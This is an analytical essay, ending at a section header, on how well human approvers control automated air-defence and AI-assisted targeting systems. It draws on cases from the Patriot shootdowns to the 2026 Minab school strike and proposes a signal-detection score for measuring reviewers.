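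The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if they believed the symbol, they had good reason not to wait, because they appeared to be the target.

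US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. The investigators concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had kept to the rules, but listed those rules among the factors that contributed to the accident, so stricter obedience would not have prevented it.

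Public accounts leave some doubt about whether the crew approved this shot or merely failed to stop it. The Ministry of Defence describes people deciding to launch, which suggests approval, while Hawley links the shootdown to the automatic mode. In either case, the crew had to judge from a symbol and an unanswered query.

### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to "ready". This changed the veto into something close to an approval, because doing nothing now prevented a launch.

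On 2 April the system registered a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 in the area, killing the pilot.

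This attack formally had human approval, but the person who gave the order meant only to prepare. The safeguard failed because the same order could make the machine fire.

The Washington Post (2004) reported a slightly different finding by Central Command, that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew the jet was there. On both accounts, people at several posts made the same mistake, so their agreement did not protect the jet.

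An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. He thinks the nature of the job matters more. A general who asked for his help described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant through such a shift and then understand the situation at once. American rules had long required "positive human control" over these systems, but nobody had defined the phrase clearly, and in his experience officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

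The Army changed its training after 2003 and now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that personnel rules still moved operators on before they were really proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. These tests are useful because they provide evidence without an accident, although Hawley gives no figures for them.

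### Wrong shots that nobody fired

The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) reports that Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 2003 war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were wrong. However, they shot down only about one in 20,000 coalition flights.

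With so many friendly flights, even a very reliable classifier is dangerous. Suppose the software mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile and never missed a real one. It would classify 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly, but it would produce 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so more than four alarms in five would be false. At one mistake in 10,000 sorties, there would still be about four false alarms for the nine real ones. A crew told only that the system is very accurate could easily trust its alarms too much. The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion without this calculation. It found that a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator control.

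None of these figures measures how often a crew stopped a wrong shot. There must have been more false classifications than shootdowns. A reporter who spent time with Patriot batteries during the war, quoted by Bode and Watts, said the screens showed ballistic missiles where there were really American aircraft or nothing at all. In most of those cases nobody fired, perhaps because an operator recognised the mistake or because the symbol disappeared before anyone had to decide. The loss of two aircraft is consistent with crews having stopped half of all wrong shots (two of four) or 99 percent of them (200 of 202).

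Accident reports can't settle this because investigators start with a shot that went wrong, and there is usually no inquiry when a crew rightly holds fire. Working backwards from a bad shot is a good way to find a mechanism, such as an IFF check that repeats what the software has already counted. But even the mechanism can remain uncertain. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot failures.

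### The Vincennes and Flight 655

The Patriot crews accepted a machine's false classification. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes reached a false conclusion themselves, even though their ship's system had given them accurate data.

On 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military jets. The aircraft flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide what it was. He fired, killing all 290 people on board.

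The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that Aegis, the ship's combat system, worked as designed and collected accurate sensor data. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so people had to judge that themselves. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what Aegis did when they write that it had correctly identified a civilian airliner. It had correctly measured the aircraft's flight, including its climb.

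| | What the data showed | What the crew concluded | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Nothing definite | An F-14 fighter | A query probably picked up another aircraft's military code, one that Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending | Never satisfactorily explained |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor | Unusually far from the centre line | In the captain's experience, airliners kept to the centre |

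Captain Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending. Three others believed the same, though perhaps not independently. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* adds that the crew thought the aircraft was flying as fast as a fighter, when it was flying slowly.

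Crowe found the altitude error the most puzzling. Bode and Watts repeat a possible explanation from later studies. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and its old number had passed to an American attack aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would presumably have seen an aircraft descending. In that case the crew drew the wrong conclusion from correct data, partly because the software's labelling misled them. Crowe suggested showing the words "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

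The case shows that human control can cause a wrong attack, since people misidentified the airliner as an F-14 and wrongly reported that it was descending. But an automatic system would not necessarily have spared it. The crew had designated the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14, and a system instructed to fire at such contacts would also have fired.

Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the captain's mind, given the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. But he was reviewing officers of his own service, whom he cleared. The captain of the frigate Sides, which had no Aegis but received the radar data over a link, judged the same aircraft differently. Bode and Watts recount that he did not fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. However, the Sides was not fighting the gunboats, so he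 could probably think more calmly.

Holding fire can also be a fatal mistake. In May 1987 the captain of another frigate, the Stark, decided not to engage an approaching Iraqi jet, which then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy afterwards stressed to its captains that they did not have to be shot at before they could fire. Any measure of human control in air defence has to count mistaken decisions to hold fire as well as wrong attacks.

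### Twenty-eight systems and a falling standard

Bode and Watts see these accidents as part of a long decline in human control. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 for close range, 11 for defending a wider area and six against ballistic missiles. They described each system's automated functions and upgrades in words rather than scoring the operator's role on a scale. Where they could find the figures, they added two indirect measures of human control: how quickly the system can fire after detecting a target in automatic mode, and how many targets it can track or engage at once. Several close-range systems reportedly need about six seconds to fire. The Russian S-400 needs nine or ten and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

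Nobody could examine 36 targets in ten seconds, which supports the claim that a veto can be meaningless in automatic mode. But the figures cover only what the machine can do at full speed, not how often crews use automatic mode or what they are ordered to check. Bode and Watts acknowledge that rules of engagement are mostly secret, and they call their entries indicative because much of the information comes from manufacturers, defence ministries and the press.

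As upgrades to air defence systems gave more of the work to software, operators became monitors who have almost no time to notice rare failures in a system they may not understand. Bode and Watts's main claim is that states have tacitly come to treat this minimal role as appropriate. They argue that this standard could undermine attempts to write a stricter one into a treaty. They also point out that at machine speed, a required approval can amount to only a few seconds in which to object.

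Bode and Watts also study two airliners shot down by air defence missiles outside the American cases, though these provide weaker evidence about automation. A Russian-made Buk shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher was probably operating without its usual radar and command vehicles, and how much of the work the crew did themselves is uncertain. In January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. An Iranian commander said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile after repeated warnings that such missiles were coming, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, a frightened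 and poorly informed person misidentified the airliner, much as on the Vincennes.

Bode and Watts chose famous accidents because they went wrong, so these cases also cannot establish that the standard has fallen. American practice became stricter after the F-18 shootdown. The Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions remained. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical adjustments that did not lead anyone to reconsider the design of these systems. They make a good case that a minimal human role is now widespread, but a weaker one that crews once exercised much better control over comparable threats.

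### Threats that leave no time

Supporters of automation can reply that these systems protect people from weapons that no crew could stop unaided, and the 2003 war supports them. Of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, the Defense Science Board counted eight as intercepted and the ninth as probably intercepted, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that such interceptions are too fast and complicated for a person to direct. A mass attack could overwhelm operators who distrusted the system and insisted on checking each shot. He thinks the Air Force's restriction took Patriot "out of the fight", since there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, though by luck Iraq fired no more of them.

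This is a convincing defence of automatic fire against ballistic missiles, but it doesn't show that the veto works. When threats arrive too fast for anyone to judge, people exercise control mainly through the limits they set in advance. The argument also doesn't excuse the loss of the Tornado. The air defence crew had a minute to decide, and narrower criteria or a working link to headquarters might have saved the aircraft without slowing the defence against ballistic missiles.

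A force could try to combine the advantages of both by letting the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles, the fastest threats, while requiring approval for everything else. The F-18 case shows the weakness of this arrangement. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but the software classified the tracks, so automatic mode also applied to a false missile track.

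## Targeting software in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, British and American investigators published at least part of what they had found. The public knows much less about the software that has helped to choose targets in Gaza, Somalia and Iran. Armed forces have made a few statements about it, journalists have interviewed mostly unnamed users, and outside groups have counted the dead. Nobody has published how many wrong nominations officers rejected, so the evidence on how much control they had is indirect.

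### The Gospel

The Israeli military has been fairly open about the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites as targets. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, told the news site Ynet that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the software produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021, and that Israel attacked about half of them. In November 2023 the military said on its website that the Gospel gives its recommendation to a human researcher, and that the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification.

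A complete match between the researcher and the machine is reassuring if the researcher looks at the evidence first and reaches the same answer independently, but a researcher who accepts whatever appears on the screen also matches the machine completely. The military's statement doesn't indicate which kind of match it measured. The targets that Israel left alone also don't show that people were rejecting bad recommendations, because a force may skip a target when it lacks aircraft or has a more urgent task.

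### Lavender and the 20-second review

Most of what the public knows about Lavender, which marks people, comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 percent were right. The army then let officers act on the list without reviewing the intelligence behind each name.

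One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man, and having "zero added value as a human". If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. The check would have caught any women among them, but it could not have caught men who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone, which were among the errors the officers mentioned.

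The 10 percent error rate is also uncertain. The officers said that the length of the list depended on where their superiors set the threshold for counting someone as a member. A lower threshold adds people against whom there is less evidence, so the share of mistakes probably rises as the list grows. A sample taken at one threshold therefore doesn't establish the error rate at another.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. In a statement to the Guardian, which published the officers' accounts at the same time, it described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it is not a list of people whom forces may attack. Analysts, it said, must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law and the military's own directives.

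The military described what its analysts must do, while Abraham's sources described what they did, so both accounts could be true if officers broke the rule or if commanders relaxed it in the first weeks. But the accounts conflict on whether the software was used to try to identify members of armed groups, unless the military was using "identify" in a narrow sense. Testimony from six people with direct experience is good evidence that some reviews were very short, but it can't establish how common such reviews were.

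The New York Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order of 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Abraham's sources had earlier given a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter, and said that it could exceed 100 for a senior commander. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack on 7 October, but said that its forces had followed the law.

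These limits matter because correctly identifying a target doesn't protect the people nearby. Suppose that each of 100 strikes kills the person targeted and five bystanders, and that ten of the 100 targets are mistakes. An officer who catches all ten saves 60 lives. The other 90 strikes still kill 450 bystanders, and the officer can't reduce that number if superiors have already accepted it. The people who set the limit had more control over those deaths than the software or the officer with 20 seconds to approve a target.

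### Maven in exercises

Much of the evidence on the American system, by contrast, comes from exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System with the companies that supply it. The comparison between about 20 people using Maven and the Iraq war cell of some 2,000 comes from this study. The corps also had a goal of making 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss.

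If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two of them had to review every target, each would have 36 seconds per review. The goal includes dismissing targets, which suggests that the corps did not expect its staff to approve every one. Planting wrong targets in such an exercise would show how many of the planted targets the staff dismiss.

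How much an analyst has to dismiss depends on the software's accuracy. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the software in 2026, but they show that the Pentagon was using Maven in real operations when people were clearly better at recognising objects in images, so an analyst with time to look could improve on its results.

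### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The US military used Maven's computer vision in war zones much earlier than outsiders knew. The software reached Iraq, Syria and an air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

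In an article published jointly in November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept used this date to compare alleged American strikes in Airwars' archive from the two years up to December 2017 with those from the two years that followed. The first, second and last rows of the table are as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog post about the article. The third row is derived from them.

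| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average death toll per strike, but that increase may be partly due to chance. If civilians were hurt in nine of the earlier strikes and about 32 of the later ones, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

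The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule requiring commanders to be nearly certain that no civilian would be hurt. Looser rules would probably have led to more strikes and more harm per strike even without the software. The Intercept acknowledged that other factors contributed and wrote that a firm conclusion is almost impossible because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven may have played a part in most of the 153 strikes or in very few.

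Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The numbers support that conclusion, and it is a fair reply to people who promised those improvements. The numbers don't support the stronger claim, suggested by the headline, that AI caused the deaths. Testing either claim would require comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same period and under the same rules, and only the Pentagon has the records for that.

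### A vehicle in Barisha

A case from Syria better illustrates how the software can affect a decision. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, with most of their surveillance trained on the building. According to Shabibi, who again relies on Manson for Maven's role, the software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle carried three men who, by the survivor's account, were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after reporters at the broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

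Maven apparently made no mistake here, because there really was a vehicle, and the detection would count as a success in figures on how accurately software detects objects. But it mattered who was in the vehicle, and the detection didn't show that. The commander had formal control, and nobody would have fired without the commander's order. Yet the men were in danger only because the software was better than people at noticing things, on a night when its users had little time to find out more.

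### The first day of the Iran war

American and Israeli forces began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's total averages about one target every 86 seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials credited Maven with identifying the most important targets and helping to choose weapons for them.

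Nobody can work out from these strike totals how long an approver spent on one building, because many first-day targets were fixed sites that the Pentagon had kept on file for years, and several people can review targets at once. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as intended and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that commanders use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory.

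### The school in Minab

On that first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) named 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, which a local prosecutor later revised to 156. News of the war had reached the school, and staff were phoning parents to fetch their children when the first missile struck between 11.15 and 11.30. A second followed within about a minute.

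The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, but a wall had separated it from the base for about ten years. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included both the school and the base. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, ruled out a stray missile and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed, so the mistake was in the choice of target.

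The mission published its findings in September 2026. According to Le Poidevin (2026), in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the attacks on the school and on a sports hall in Lamerd, and that both were war crimes. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) names the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks and describes the school as "clearly identifiable". Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States had known of a substantial risk that the strike would hit a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

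"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the findings are not legally binding. The White House called the work of the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. As AP reported them, neither reply addressed how a school came to be on a target list. Central Command denied responsibility for Lamerd. On Minab, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the deaths "correlated" with an American attack, the closest the military has come to a public admission.

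### What investigators reportedly found

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Lawmakers say the officer in charge of the investigation submitted a draft in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Outsiders therefore know about the causes only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* cites people briefed on the preliminary findings, who said that the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the school as a military target when it passed the file to Central Command. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error.

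Bloomberg went further in September, drawing on officials involved in the internal review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, summarises three failures from Bloomberg's investigation:

- **Old intelligence.** The wall and the separate entrances were in place by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military database.
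- **Staff cuts.** The Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no specialist looked at the site before the strike.
- **Overreliance on AI.** With Maven, staff did in minutes the work on target lists that had once taken hours. Some of them reportedly expected the software to point out old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't.

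Erfan's headline overstates this, since Bloomberg's sources named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes Bloomberg's reporting more carefully. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and some people at Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

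The expectation that Maven would find bad intelligence is a good example of automation bias by omission. Palantir, which makes the software, told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. If both accounts are right, some users were counting on a check that the company had never agreed to provide. The tracing condition is meant to expose this kind of gap, in which nobody who fully understood the software also saw the check as their own duty.

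In July, CNN's sources gave an account that is hard to reconcile with this one. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays three of them as saying that the target-development platform did contain alerts calling for someone to re-verify the old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for the sake of "expediency". Harici, a Turkish outlet that appears to relay the same report, adds that a target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Two sources in Harici's account blamed senior commanders' decision to disregard the warnings.

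The alerts may have been in one system and the recommendations in another, so that a person working in Maven never saw the alerts. Or Bloomberg's sources and CNN's may disagree. How much the approval was worth depends heavily on whether the warnings reached the approver. An approver who received no warning lacked the means to notice the mistake, but a senior officer who went ahead with warnings on the screen had control over this target and used it badly.

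### People or software

Some commentators have treated blame for the strike as a choice between humans and AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Lawfare published a similar argument, noting that an American strike killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, two years before Project Maven began. In October 2026, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision.

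Petraeus is very probably right, since American procedure requires a human decision and no source has suggested that anyone bypassed it. But he was giving his own assessment, without published findings to base it on. His remark also leaves open the more useful question of whether the person who made the decision could have known that the building was a school. The Afghan case shows that armed forces can hit protected buildings without this software, so an error like Minab could have happened without Maven. Maven may still have made such an error more likely by letting far fewer people prepare far more targets in the time available.

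### What the final call could have caught

No public record shows what the approver in the Minab case saw, how long they looked, or whether they considered the school separately from the rest of the compound. The reports do indicate which checks would have revealed the mistake.

| Check | What it would have revealed | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the target file | Nothing, since it described a military facility | The file went to Central Command with the wrong label |
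| Looking at satellite images from 2018 or later | A wall, separate entrances and a playground | Staff relied on outdated images |
| Searching for the site on the internet | A school website with years of photographs | The Pentagon would not comment |
| Finding the 2019 analyst's note | That somebody had already noticed the changes | The note was in a separate system |
| Asking a civilian-harm specialist | Probably the school, if the specialist used recent images | No specialist reviewed the site |
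| Acting on an alert about old intelligence | That the record needed checking | Commanders ignored the alerts, by CNN's account |

An approver who did only the first of these could not have caught the error. The file and Maven's recommendation would have agreed because both rested on the same old record, as with the Patriot crew's radar symbol and unanswered query. More time with the file would not have helped. Even a well-rested officer might have approved the target, and most of the remedies for automation bias would have made no difference.

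Any of the other checks could have supplied information that the record lacked, and they were not difficult. If looking at a recent satellite image and searching the internet takes ten minutes per site, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 people. The ten specialists Central Command used to have could have done this in just over two days, and the one who remained would have needed about four weeks. The school stayed in the same place, so the work could have been done at any time in the previous eight years, when the people doing it would not have been under fire.

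Attackers have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and they can do much more to check a fixed building with its own website than a launcher about to drive away. The pace of the first day may have left the officer who gave the final approval no time to check the building, but it is a poor excuse for the failure to do so earlier.

The table leaves out a check of live drone video because nobody has reported whether one was possible. A drone over Minab at eleven that morning would have shown children in a schoolyard and parents arriving at the gate. But the approver may have made the decision a few hours earlier, when live video might have shown nothing useful. An approval given before school began could have been reasonable based on the available images and still have required someone to look again before launch.

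In 2019 an analyst looked at the place instead of its label and spotted the change, but this observation did not reach the person who approved the strike. Davidovic argues that approvers mostly reason from what an earlier stage has selected. That fits Minab well, although much of the selection there came from databases and budget decisions and required no AI agent.

### More software to check the software

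The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven system since the strike. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike are stricter. Officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself.

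Using information from public sources is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it doesn't depend on the military's own records. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts had recommended something similar, such as an automatic comparison with Google Maps that would refer anomalies to a person. A program can run that comparison on 13,000 targets, and in the Minab case it might well have found the school.

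Whether more automatic checking reduces wrong strikes depends on what people do with the targets it doesn't flag. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and that reviewers working without the new check catch half of them, leaving ten. With the check, the software flags 15 of the 20, and reviewers handle every flag correctly. If they examine the remaining targets as carefully as before, two or three errors remain. If they stop examining them because the software didn't flag them, five remain. But if the software flags only eight and reviewers stop examining the rest, 12 errors remain, two more than without the check. Some staff at Central Command were apparently relying on Maven to warn them before it had any such function, so they are unlikely to rely on it less now.

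The changes leave two weaknesses. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong record can reappear in the next list unless a person corrects it at the source. And if CNN's sources are right, the military had alerts before the Minab strike and went ahead anyway. Better alerts won't prevent that unless someone has to resolve them before the target can advance to the next step.

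The software is getting faster. Press reports in June 2026 described an agentic tool that can offer commanders new target options within seconds. Such a tool could be useful when a planned strike falls through, if every site it draws on has already gone through the slow checks. If it proposes a site that nobody has looked at since 2013, a ten-minute check could reveal a playground there. But an officer who insists on that check will look like the cause of the delay, because the tool suggested the site in seconds.

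## How to test and strengthen an approver's control

It is easy to see how long an officer's check delayed a strike, but harder to see whether such checks stop wrong attacks. Finding out requires a measure of control and a set of target nominations already known to be right or wrong.

### A score for telling right nominations from wrong ones

A simple measure is the share of wrong nominations a reviewer rejects minus the share of right ones they reject. A reviewer who rejects every wrong nomination and no right one scores 1, while one whose rejections are unrelated to whether a nomination is wrong scores about 0.

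Suppose software nominates 200 targets, of which 20 are wrong. Four imaginary reviewers go through the list:

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected (of 20) | Right ones rejected (of 180) | Score | Wrong attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 18 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 18 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 20 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 180 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

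Reviewer B rejects a tenth of the software's nominations but does no better than someone who rejects them at random. Reviewer A rejects only 14 more nominations than B, and all 14 are incorrect nominations. Without the subtraction, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for this score. If the force attacked all 200 targets, it would be right 90 percent of the time. Reviewer A lets four wrong nominations through and rejects 18 right ones, so A is right 89 percent of the time. By that standard A makes things slightly worse, despite preventing 16 of the 20 wrong attacks. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a study of how AI advice affects people's judgement, warns that designs with the same accuracy can produce different patterns of error, and that expertise doesn't protect people from this. Researchers still rely heavily on accuracy.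 In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 16 of them reported the accuracy of the final decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether the AI was right.

The score is based on signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well people tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of errors the checker catches, F is the share of correct items the checker wrongly changes, and z converts a share into a position on the standard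 bell curve. Reviewer A has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1, and reviewer B has a d′ of 0.

The subtraction is easier to explain to a commander, but d′ is better at separating perceptiveness from strictness. According to the theory, a colleague who was as perceptive as A but rejected 30 percent of the right nominations would catch about 19 of the 20 wrong ones. This colleague would have the same d′ as A but a slightly lower subtraction score of 0.65.

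How strict a reviewer should be depends on how bad a wrong attack is compared with losing a sound target. If the two are equally bad, the reviewer should reject only nominations that are more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong attack is ten times as bad, the reviewer should reject any nomination with more than a one-in-11 chance of being wrong. One nomination in ten on this list is wrong, so by that standard a reviewer who knew nothing else about the targets should reject them all. But losing a sound target can also lead to deaths, for example if it is a launcher about to fire. Commanders should therefore tell reviewers how much worse they consider one mistake than the other.

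### Seven minutes or 43 seconds

Three reviewers working eight hours each without breaks have 1,440 minutes in total. If one reviewer checks each nomination, they can spend 7.2 minutes on each of 200 nominations, or about 43 seconds on each of 2,000.

If a tenth of the longer list is also wrong, it contains 200 wrong nominations. Even if reviewers still caught 80 percent of them, as A did, they would let 40 through. If haste halved that share to 40 percent, they would let 120 through. To keep spending 7.2 minutes on each nomination, the force would need 30 reviewers or would have to hold back 1,800 nominations.

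Some checks also take much longer than others. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that confirming that a picture shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driving breaks the law. Similarly, an officer might recognise a lorry in 43 seconds but would need longer to find out who else is in a house.

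### What an approver needs besides time

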